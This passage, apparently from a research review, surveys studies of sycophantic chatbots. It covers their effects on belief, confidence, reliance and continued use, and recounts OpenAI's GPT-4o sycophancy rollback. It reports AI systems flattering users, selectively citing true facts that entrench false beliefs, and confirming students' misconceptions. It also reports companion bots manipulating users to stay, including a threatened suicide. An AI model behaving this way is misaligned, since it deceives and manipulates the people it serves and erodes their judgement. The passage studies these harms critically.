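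A fifth agent had instructions to validate participants enthusiastically, but could choose sequences as it liked. With that agent, 11.8% found the rule.

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the default agent, a gap of 23.6 percentage points (p < 0.001). The other differences are much less certain. Users of the fitting agent did not find the rule significantly less often than users of the contradicting agent (p = 0.14), although the researchers had predicted that they would. Users of the default agent found it less often than users of the contradicting agent, but the difference was significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.043).

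The results for confidence are clearer. Among participants who never found the rule, those with the fitting agent became 10.5 points more confident in a wrong answer, while those with the contradicting agent became 15.8 points less confident. The 10.5-point rise is much smaller than the 44 points that two fitting examples added in the worked example. But many participants may have started out fairly confident, and people may not update as strongly as they should under the formula.

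Random sequences probably worked best because they broke several patterns at once. A sequence such as 2, 8, 14 contradicts "goes up in twos" but still suggests even spacing. People who saw random sequences also lost most of their confidence, and about 70% of them still failed to find the rule. Losing confidence was reasonable for those with a wrong answer, but it may have been unpleasant. In this group, 16% left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the group whose sequences fitted their guesses.

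Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default agent behaved much like the one instructed to confirm guesses. However, their test counted discovery rates up to 11.9 percentage points apart as equivalent, so a rate of 17% would match the default's 5.9%. The finding also doesn't show that the default agent's behaviour came from a tendency to please users. A model trained to continue text may produce 8, 10, 12 after 2, 4, 6 because it is the obvious continuation, and Batista and Griffiths list this among several possible causes.

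### When the user knows about the bias

The user in this argument doesn't suspect the agent. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested whether suspicion would protect her by simulating conversations between a chatbot and a perfectly rational user in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They wanted to explain why some people became dangerously sure of outlandish beliefs after long chats.

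In each round, the simulated user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question, choosing each answer with a probability equal to her confidence in it. The chatbot has two new facts and mentions one. Of all facts, 60% point to the true answer and 40% to the false one. An impartial chatbot picks a fact at random, while a sycophantic one picks whichever supports what the user just said, or invents one. The researchers counted how often simulated users became at least 99% sure of the false answer within 100 rounds.

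This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened half the time with one that always flattered and could invent facts, because the user became convinced of whichever side she happened to voice first. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in only a tenth of its replies raised the rate significantly.

Stopping the chatbot from inventing facts reduced the problem but did not remove it. The reason follows from the researchers' settings. If the user voices the false view, a chatbot with two facts can find a true one that supports it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). If she voices the true view, it has to mention a fact against it only when both facts point that way, which happens 16% of the time (0.4²). For a user whose confidence in the false answer is q, the share of facts that support the false answer is therefore

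0.64q + 0.16(1 − q)

When a user is 50% sure of the false answer, 40% of the facts she hears from an agreeable chatbot will support it, the same as with an impartial chatbot. When she is 90% sure, 59% will. Once a run of bad luck has made her more than about 71% sure, most of the facts she hears will support the false answer, even though they are all true.

Chandra and colleagues then simulated a user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out how often it was. This user was much less likely to be misled, but it still happened. When the chatbot could invent facts, the risk was highest if up to half of its replies were sycophantic. Above that rate, the user detected the sycophancy and stopped listening to the chatbot. A chatbot limited to true facts misled the user more often than one that could invent them, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect.

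A simulation can show that knowing about the bias doesn't guarantee safety, but it can't show how often real people go wrong. The simulated user hears only from the chatbot for 100 rounds, while a real user could ask a friend. Real people may also be worse than she is at allowing for the bias. Chandra and colleagues mention two men whose chat transcripts show that they came to suspect flattery but carried on believing. The warning banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tested also had little effect on how sure people were that they had been in the right.

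### One-sided facts in political conversations

Political opinions have no hidden rule to discover, so experiments on them measure how extreme and how certain people become. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people in total. PsyPost describes the designs:

- **First experiment.** 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control with an agent that validated their view, an agent that questioned it or a default agent. A control group talked about dogs and cats.
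- **Second experiment.** 1,019 people did the same with GPT-5, discussing abortion, immigration or universal healthcare.
- **Third experiment.** 1,183 people talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. Some of the validating and questioning agents gave facts, and others gave none.

The validating agent made people's attitudes slightly more extreme and certain, while the questioning agent made them slightly less so. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating agent raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, while the questioning agent lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. The two agents therefore contributed almost equally to the gap of about 5 points in extremity between them. In Song and colleagues' trust ratings, by contrast, the challenging agent's low score accounted for the whole gap.

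However, the control group didn't discuss politics, so talking about gun control for a few minutes might have made people's views firmer whoever they talked to. The default agent provides a partial check on this, because it did not significantly increase how extreme people's views were, although the researchers had expected it to.

After talking to a validating agent, users were also more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, even though an agent's support for someone's view on immigration is almost no evidence of their empathy. People enjoyed these conversations more and preferred the validating agents when they could choose. They also tended to see those agents as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased, although the researchers had instructed both to take a side.

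The third experiment separated one-sided facts from validation. If a user favours universal healthcare, for example, one agent might offer a fact that supports that view, such as "You're right, and countries that have it often spend less per person." Another might offer only validation, such as "You're right, and you've clearly thought hard about this."

Iyer reports that people who talked to the validating agent ended up with more extreme attitudes than those who talked to the questioning one, but only when the agents gave facts. This fits Batista and Griffiths's argument that selected evidence changes beliefs. Enjoyment depended mainly on validation, so the part of an agreeable reply that users enjoy and are most likely to notice may not be the part that changes their minds.

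Approval alone may matter more in personal conflicts than on political issues. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a supportive agent made people more certain they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship, even though the users had supplied the facts. People already know that others disagree with them about immigration, so a chatbot's agreement gives them little new information. Someone wondering whether they treated a sister unfairly may have no other opinion to go on.

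The political results seem to conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that a chatbot brought people with opposite inclinations closer together. According to the abstract quoted by Human Progress, this held on average across 30 kinds of decision and contradicted the vast majority of experts' predictions. But their chatbot still offered some arguments for the other side, while the agents that made political views more extreme were instructed to validate. The default agent in the political experiments is more comparable to their chatbot, and it did not significantly change how extreme people's views were. There is therefore only weak evidence that ordinary chatbots push people further towards their existing positions. Batista and Griffiths found that a default agent raised confidence, but in their task the agent only chose sequences and had no counterarguments to mention.

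### Novices with a practical problem

In the machine-learning experiment by Bo and colleagues, agreement affected students' results as well as their opinions. The experiment used two programs, one that predicted people's incomes and one that predicted the quality of wine. Each contained four planted faults, and students had 10 to 15 minutes to repair it. The researchers scored the repairs from 0% (no better than the faulty version) to 100% (as good as a version with every fault fixed).

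Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the chatbot that corrected their misconceptions and 5% with the one that confirmed them. The 5% improvement was not significantly above zero. The 44-point gap has a margin of error of about 27 points, so the harm is well established, though its size is uncertain.

Students asked the two chatbots a similar number of questions based on misconceptions and relied on them about equally often, but following unhelpful advice took up 47% of their work with the confirming chatbot and 3% with the correcting one. One student asked about a fault that wasn't there, received code to fix it, and spent several turns trying to get the code to run. The student said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

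The researchers also gave students 12 statements about each program before and after the chat, and asked how sure they were that each was true or false. Scores ran from −100 for complete confidence in the wrong answer to 100 for complete confidence in the right one. After adjusting for students' earlier scores, scores were 21.6 points lower with the confirming chatbot than with the correcting one. For students who often used language models, the estimated gap was only about 4 points, though this figure is imprecise. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the chatbots, so the effect was on how strongly students held their beliefs.

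In Bo and colleagues' study, the correcting chatbot reduced students' confidence in wrong beliefs, while the confirming chatbot produced no significant change in those beliefs. The confirming chatbot harmed students' work mainly by failing to correct them. These results support a milder claim than the paper's statement that sycophancy can reinforce misconceptions.

The effects were probably larger in this experiment than they would be in everyday use. A separate model that had seen the solutions identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to both chatbots, whereas an ordinary chatbot would have missed some of them. The researchers also asked students to begin with their own theories, because in a pilot the two chatbots behaved alike when people asked open questions such as "tell me what's wrong with the code", which gave the confirming chatbot little to agree with.

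### Warmth without agreement

A friendly agent can influence users' judgement even if it doesn't know what they think. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot showed its answer before participants had expressed any view, so it couldn't have been agreeing with them. It answered three of the six questions correctly.

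Half of the participants saw answers from a neutral chatbot. The others saw the same answers rewritten to include emojis, emotional words, "Amazing question!" at the start and a friendly offer of more help at the end. Because the content stayed the same, this is one of the cleaner tests of tone, although "Amazing question!" is also mild praise. Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78.

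People were more likely to choose a wrong answer from a warm chatbot than from a neutral one (p = 0.03). Warmth roughly doubled the odds, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.9 times. If someone accepted 40% of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers, an increase of roughly this size would mean accepting about 58% of the warm chatbot's.

Warmth may make people slightly more willing to accept any answer from a chatbot, right or wrong. Yazan and colleagues present their result as evidence that warmth makes people rely on errors, but the effect was nearly as large when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. The effect for right answers just missed significance (p = 0.057), as did the effect for all answers together (p = 0.077).

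Warmth also did not significantly reduce the number of correct answers, even on the questions where the chatbot was wrong. This is possible because each question had three wrong options, so someone who distrusted the neutral chatbot's wrong answer could easily choose another wrong one. As with the emails in Naveed and Fain's study, the final answers showed no reliable harm, although the chatbot's manner had affected people as they worked.

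Warmth also had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answers with a web search or another chatbot. In the imagined conflicts that Cheng and colleagues used, a warm style had no significant effect on willingness to make amends, according to The Decoder, but agreement reduced it.

### Whether trust followed the quality of the help

The students who repaired programs rated the two chatbots about equally, but after using the correcting chatbot, they felt that they had improved the program more and had been more engaged in the task. They seem to have noticed that their results were better without giving the chatbot credit. With only 24 students, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in the ratings.

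In the question-answering experiment, Yazan and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted chatbots in general. Participants who trusted chatbots more answered more accurately when the chatbot was right and less accurately when it was wrong. These effects cancelled out, so trust was not significantly related to overall accuracy.

Whether the chatbot was right also made no detectable difference to whether people checked its answers. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. Those who trusted chatbots were much less likely to check, but participants rated their trust after the task, so some may have lost trust because their checks had exposed mistakes.

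Participants were no better at targeting their suspicion. Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot tended to reject its answer, which helped them when it was wrong but hurt them when it was right. Participants could still tell good answers from bad to some extent, since their odds of accepting a correct answer were about three times their odds of accepting a wrong one. Consulting another AI tool was linked to higher accuracy, but looking things up on ordinary websites was not, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict.

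People who reported greater familiarity with AI and chatbots gave more correct answers when the chatbot was wrong, and did not do significantly worse when it was right.

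## How agreement affects continued use

Researchers use "engagement" for both enjoyment and repeated use, so a study can find that agreement increases engagement without showing that anyone comes back. People can enjoy talking to an agreeable chatbot and never use it again, or they can keep using a chatbot they no longer enjoy, out of habit or because they have nobody else to ask.

### Five measures of engagement

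The table lists common measures, from the least direct evidence of continued use to the most direct.

| Measure | Why it can mislead | Result for agreeable agents |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | People may not want to repeat a pleasant conversation | Usually higher than for challenging agents |
| Turns in a paid session | Payments and the researchers' rules affect the length | No difference in Naveed and Fain's discussions |
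| Intention to return | It costs nothing to say yes | 13% higher than for a critical agent in Cheng and colleagues' experiment |
| Choice between agents | People have to pick one, even if they would rather stop | 54.6% chose a sycophantic agent out of three |
| Voluntary return over weeks | Habits, reminders and new features also bring people back | Reportedly higher in a company test of one ChatGPT update |

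These measures can give conflicting results even for one person. Suppose a user asks whether to send her landlord an angry email. An agreeable agent tells her to go ahead, and she leaves happy after two messages. A challenging agent asks what she wants the email to achieve, and she argues with it for ten messages. The agreeable agent scores higher on enjoyment and the challenging one on turns, but neither result shows which agent she will use next month. Similarly, Hall and Hart found that people enjoyed the validating chatbot more but wrote longer replies to the challenging one.

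Paid use can also differ greatly from voluntary use. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants could earn a bonus of up to $10 a week for taking part regularly, and both groups took part about 6.6 days a week.

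Four weeks after the study, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Fourteen of the chatbot users (22%) had continued at all once the payments stopped, compared with 40 of the word-game players (62%). Six chatbot users and 26 players were still active when surveyed. The two activities would have seemed equally habit-forming based on use during the study alone.

The follow-up relied on people's own reports, and some may have played these popular games before the study. It also didn't directly test the effect of agreement, because everyone in the chatbot group used the same app.

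### The support people want

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim et al.) reports five studies with 3,075 people in total. In the first, 228 people described a personal situation and rated how important several kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI system. In the second, 391 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral agent and rated the support they received.

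The table gives the differences as Cohen's d.

| Kind of support | Wanted more from close people than from AI | Sycophantic agent rated higher than neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation and recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty (confidence about what to do next) | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Informational (advice and new perspectives) | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |

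The sycophantic agent did best on emotional and esteem support, which people had said they wanted much more from friends and family than from AI. It was no better on information, the one kind of support they wanted about equally from both. People may therefore start using an agent for advice and find that it also gives them the emotional and esteem support they usually get from friends.

In the third study, 592 people discussed a situation with one of the two agents, then thought about raising it with someone they would normally confide in. Those who had used the sycophantic agent expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand them (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (d = 0.26). Both effects were larger when the confidant was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner.

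People who feel they have talked enough about a problem have less reason to call a friend, but also less reason to reopen the chat that evening. A satisfying chatbot could therefore get fewer messages about each problem and still be the first place people go with the next one.

### Three weeks of conversations

The fourth study provides the main evidence on repeated exposure to sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging agent, or to a control group with no agent. People with an agent had four conversations a week for three weeks, choosing from 16 personal topics. The researchers wrote the topics around questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical support for these could do harm.

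Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to ask their agent and people close to them for personal advice. They generally preferred people, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic agent than with the neutral one (d = 0.19). By the end, users of the sycophantic agent were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. The difference between the two agents appeared early and lasted throughout the trial.

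Mediation analyses linked 59% of this effect to feeling understood by the agent, 48% to finding the conversations helpful and 34% to feeling better afterwards. The percentages add up to more than 100% because the three overlap, so the analyses can't show how much each contributed on its own. Greater certainty didn't explain the effect, and users of the sycophantic agent were no more certain of their views than users of the neutral one.

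Feeling understood was also the only reaction to the conversations that grew over the three weeks. Mood and certainty stayed flat or fell slightly. Feeling understood rose slightly with both the sycophantic and the neutral agent, but started higher and rose faster with the sycophantic one. The agents kept no memory of earlier conversations, so the increase can't have come from an agent learning about its user.

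Social satisfaction was lower with the sycophantic agent than with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70, as described in the first section), but participants didn't spend significantly less time with other people (d = −0.03). Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people had started comparing their friends with the agent. Participants felt more understood by people than by the agent, but the gap was 0.56 points with the neutral agent and only 0.13 points with the sycophantic one. This narrower gap statistically explained 41% of the fall in satisfaction.

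This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm. The researchers calculated the gap partly from how understood people felt by others, which is probably related to social satisfaction whether or not they use an agent. They tested one alternative explanation, that the agent had turned users against the people they discussed. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic agent didn't make users blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did, though three weeks of such conversations might.

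The trial can't show whether agreement keeps people coming back in ordinary life. The researchers chose each person's agent, scheduled the conversations and required seven to 20 turns in each. They also paid a $10 bonus to people who completed all 12 conversations.

Dropout is the trial's closest measure of voluntary return. In the groups with an agent, 15.7% of people failed to complete every conversation, and the rate didn't differ significantly between agents. If agreement had made people much more eager to return, fewer users of the sycophantic agent might have dropped out. But the bonus gave everyone a reason to stay, which could have hidden a moderate effect.

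### A choice of three agents

In the fifth study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people each discuss a personal situation with all three agents, for three turns per agent, without knowing how the agents differed. Participants then picked the agent they would most like to continue talking to, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. The published test statistic implies that about 25% and 20% chose the other two.

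People who chose the sycophantic agent were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging agent more often said it gave the most objective advice. Some people therefore seem to recognise objectivity and value it enough to choose a less supportive agent.

The majority is narrow: about 45% chose an agent that did not actively affirm them, and the margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points. The neutral agent was also more neutral than most commercial chatbots, so the study doesn't show that people would leave their usual chatbot for a more agreeable one.

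Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that letting users choose a chatbot's style is unlikely to protect them from sycophancy, because many will choose a sycophantic one. Their result supports this for a first choice, but three turns may be too few for people to tire of constant support.

### Whether the appeal fades

If Heyselaar is right that social responses to a technology depend on its novelty, the benefits of an agreeable manner should fade as people get used to the technology. *Is the Media Equation a Flash in the Pan?* (Pfeifer and Bickmore, 2011) tested how social responses to a computer changed over about 40 days. The 25 participants, 23 of them women, were 55 to 68 years old and received $1 for each day they used the system.

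All participants talked to an animated exercise counsellor on their home computers. Each session ended with a question about how many minutes they had walked the day before. The counsellor asked 13 people this question, and the other 12 saw it as text. Participants wore pedometers so the researchers could check whether they logged in more readily after an active day, when they had something good to report.

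They did, but the pattern changed over time. In the published model, the effect of the previous day's steps on the log-odds of logging in on day t was

Character: 0.18 + 0.030t

Text: 0.77 − 0.012t

On the first day, the effect was weaker with the character (0.18 against 0.77). It was equal in both groups after about two weeks, and much stronger with the character by day 40 (1.38 against 0.28). Pfeifer and Bickmore had expected it to fade in both groups. They interpret the effect as a wish to make a good impression, which would mean that this social response to the character grew with repetition.

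A study of 25 people is weak evidence about users in general. Participants also decided whether to log in before they reached the only question that differed, so the effect must have depended on what they remembered or expected. An active day might have left people in a better mood for a counselling session.

If the interpretation is right, people may avoid an agent when they have failures to report. An agent that excused every missed walk would remove this reason to stay away, but it might also remove the satisfaction of reporting a good day, because its approval would no longer depend on what the user had done. Pfeifer and Bickmore didn't vary how approving the counsellor was, so they tested neither possibility.

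A much larger trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), found that some reactions fade while others grow. The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of a model for four weeks, with a 5-to-10-minute conversation every weekday. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", but didn't set out to vary agreement. The more relationship-seeking versions joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in the user, while the less relationship-seeking ones were cold and formal.

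In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the difference was only 4 points. Ratings of the friendly versions had fallen by 0.17 points per session, while those of the formal versions had risen by 0.19. Over 19 further sessions, this comes to

19 × (0.17 + 0.19) ≈ 6.8 points

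which accounts for almost all of the lost advantage. Half of the change thus came from people warming to the formal agents. A single session would have missed this, and so would a company that trains its model on first impressions. People also found the two kinds of agent about equally helpful, and this hardly changed.

However, participants' attachment increased. Their sadness about conversations ending rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and by slightly more with the relationship-seeking versions. After a month, people who had used those versions were also 5.8 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" an agent more while "liking" it less, a distinction they take from addiction research.

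They classed 23% of participants as showing this pattern. About a quarter of people would fit it if liking and wanting rose or fell at random, so that share isn't alarming in itself. The comparison between agents is more informative. The pattern was roughly 4 percentage points more common among people who used a relationship-seeking version than among those who used a relationship-avoiding one, or about one more person for every 23. The rise in sadness came mainly from the last week, when everyone was about to lose access, so some of it may have been regret that the study was ending.

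At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their agent, and 44% did. This is more convincing evidence than a rating because saying goodbye took some effort. But participants didn't say goodbye significantly more often to the relationship-seeking versions, partly because many also said goodbye to the most formal version.

Kirk and colleagues found that people felt less understood by their agents as the weeks went on, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found the opposite. Agreement might explain the difference, since an agent that supports the user's reasoning gives more evidence of understanding than one that makes jokes and small talk about itself. The studies also asked about understanding in different ways, and many of Kirk and colleagues' participants discussed politics rather than their own lives.

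People liked moderately relationship-seeking versions best and rated the most extreme one lower. Similarly, Yu and Rau found that trust had already fallen by the level at which support turned into flattery. A company looking for the most appealing agent might therefore choose one that pleases users without being obvious about it.

### Companions over months

Studies of companion apps last longer, but most have no comparison group. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of those, 108 (25%) had stopped using the app.

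People who had made the chatbot a bigger part of their everyday lives at the start were more likely to continue using it (odds ratio 1.95). Neither using it mainly for companionship (1.03) nor confiding in it (0.85) made a detectable difference. Habit may therefore predict continued use better than emotional closeness does. The true dropout rate could be well above 25%, since people who had lost interest in the app were probably less likely to answer a survey about it.

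Zhang and colleagues found that users who were more involved with their chatbots at the follow-up spent less time with other people in person and reported lower well-being. They measured involvement and these outcomes at the same time, so they can't tell which came first. The MIT Media Lab, in research with OpenAI, also found that longer daily use was associated with worse outcomes, without evidence that it caused them. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks with a sycophantic agent didn't change how much time people spent with others. Heavy use may reduce social contact only over a longer period, or people with little company may use companion chatbots more.

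Interviews suggest why some people return to an AI companion after leaving it. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were, or had been, in a romantic relationship with one. Participants valued the validation and constant availability, and some said the relationship felt like a drug they couldn't quit. Relationships ended when the companion's continuity broke down or users found the companion inadequate, but people often went back.

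Six of the 16 relationships had ended, four of them within three months. The other ten were continuing, and all had lasted more than three months. This is consistent with many people leaving early and the rest staying for a long time, but the sample is small and the researchers looked for people with strong attachments.

Previous companions can also affect how people see a new agent. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 companion users talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, their views of it had begun to resemble their views of their own companions. Someone used to an affectionate companion might therefore become attached to a fairly plain agent, which makes it harder to tell whether they keep using it because of how it behaves.

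A product can inspire strong attachment in some users without keeping most of them. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, about 100,000 people, or 0.1% of ChatGPT users, still chose it every day, according to Fortune (2026). They had to choose an old model over the default, so the figure understates how many people might have liked it. But it shows that the protests described in the section on personas may have represented few users.

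### How approval can lead to more agreement

Companies can see directly which users come back without being paid to, and they can use users' reactions to train the next version of a model. If users approve of agreeable replies, training on that approval makes such replies more common, usage rises, and the company has a reason to keep training this way.

The best-documented case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained it. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, receives scores for them and becomes more likely to write replies like those that scored highly. The scores combine several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

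OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 for quality and gets a thumbs-up 70% of the time, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and gets a thumbs-up 80% of the time. If approval has weight w and quality has weight 1 − w, the scores are

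Honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.7w

Flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.8w

With equal weights, the honest reply scores 0.75 and the flattering reply 0.70. If approval has more than two thirds of the weight, the flattering reply scores higher and training starts to favour it, even though users' taste for flattery hasn't changed.

Before the release, OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem.

| Check | Result | Why it failed to stop the release |
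|---|---|---|
| Standard tests of abilities and behaviour | Generally good | They weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy |
| A/B test, which compares versions among real users | Users seemed to like the update | Approval can rise because of flattery |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model was slightly "off" | OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None | It wasn't part of the release process |

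OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Four of them said that people in an A/B test preferred a version of ChatGPT known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that HH was too eager to validate users and keep conversations going.

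This is the most direct evidence that making a chatbot more agreeable can make people return to it more often by choice, because the users were unpaid and could leave at any time. But neither the company nor the journalists give figures. The update also changed ChatGPT's memory and used newer data, so some people may have returned because the chatbot remembered more about them.

The public reaction was much worse than the A/B test had suggested. Users complained almost at once, and one showed a ChatGPT reply that described a café serving soggy cereal as having potential. The people who complained may not have been typical, and once they pointed out the flattery, others could recognise it more easily. A user who gives a thumbs-up to one pleasant reply may also dislike the same behaviour after seeing it in many replies.

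OpenAI said in its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional trial phase for users who want to give feedback before a release.

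The rollback didn't remove all the excess agreement. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI returned to a version from late March, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. In October, after the switch to the less agreeable GPT-5, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by year's end.

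In December 2025, Altman asked employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that these signals include one-click feedback, and that relying on them had greatly increased GPT-4o's daily use, an increase that one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. According to a passage of the article quoted by the blogger ziyunli, OpenAI also trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on such signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning.

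Altman believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on user feedback, and such feedback can also teach a model to be clearer or more useful. Training on approval therefore risks creating this loop but does not always do so. Experiments show that users often rate agreement more highly than criticism, and OpenAI says that user feedback probably increased sycophancy. The evidence that agreement increases usage is weaker, because it comes from employees' accounts of models that differed in several ways.

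### Other ways to keep people talking

HH both validated users and tried to prolong conversations, but an agent can do either without the other. Suppose a user asks late at night whether to text his ex. An agent that replies "Yes, text her. Good night" agrees with him and ends the conversation. One that replies "I'd wait until morning. What are you hoping she'll say?" disagrees and invites another message. If the second agent has longer conversations, its question may be the reason.

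Some companion agents use much stronger tactics. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) draws on the same interviews and on chat excerpts that most participants shared. Companions coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care and pushed for a more intense relationship. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. Some also provoked arguments, so an agent can hold a user's attention by disagreeing.

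Chen and Hiniker see these behaviours as designs that serve a company at the user's expense. Their evidence shows what the companions wrote, but not what caused them to write it. A company might have designed the behaviour deliberately, or a model might have learned it from romantic fiction. The effect on a user who feels guilty about leaving could be the same.

Chat logs suggest that some behaviours go with longer conversations. The 2026 paper *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examined the messages of people who often talked to chatbots at great length. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest as after other messages, and for over 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. They also continued longer after the chatbot ascribed grand significance to something, a behaviour closer to flattery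 than the other two.

These are correlations, and users who were already absorbed in a conversation may have been more likely to prompt such messages. A fair test of agreement would vary only how often the agent agrees, keep its questions, displays of affection and memory the same, and record which participants return once they are no longer paid.
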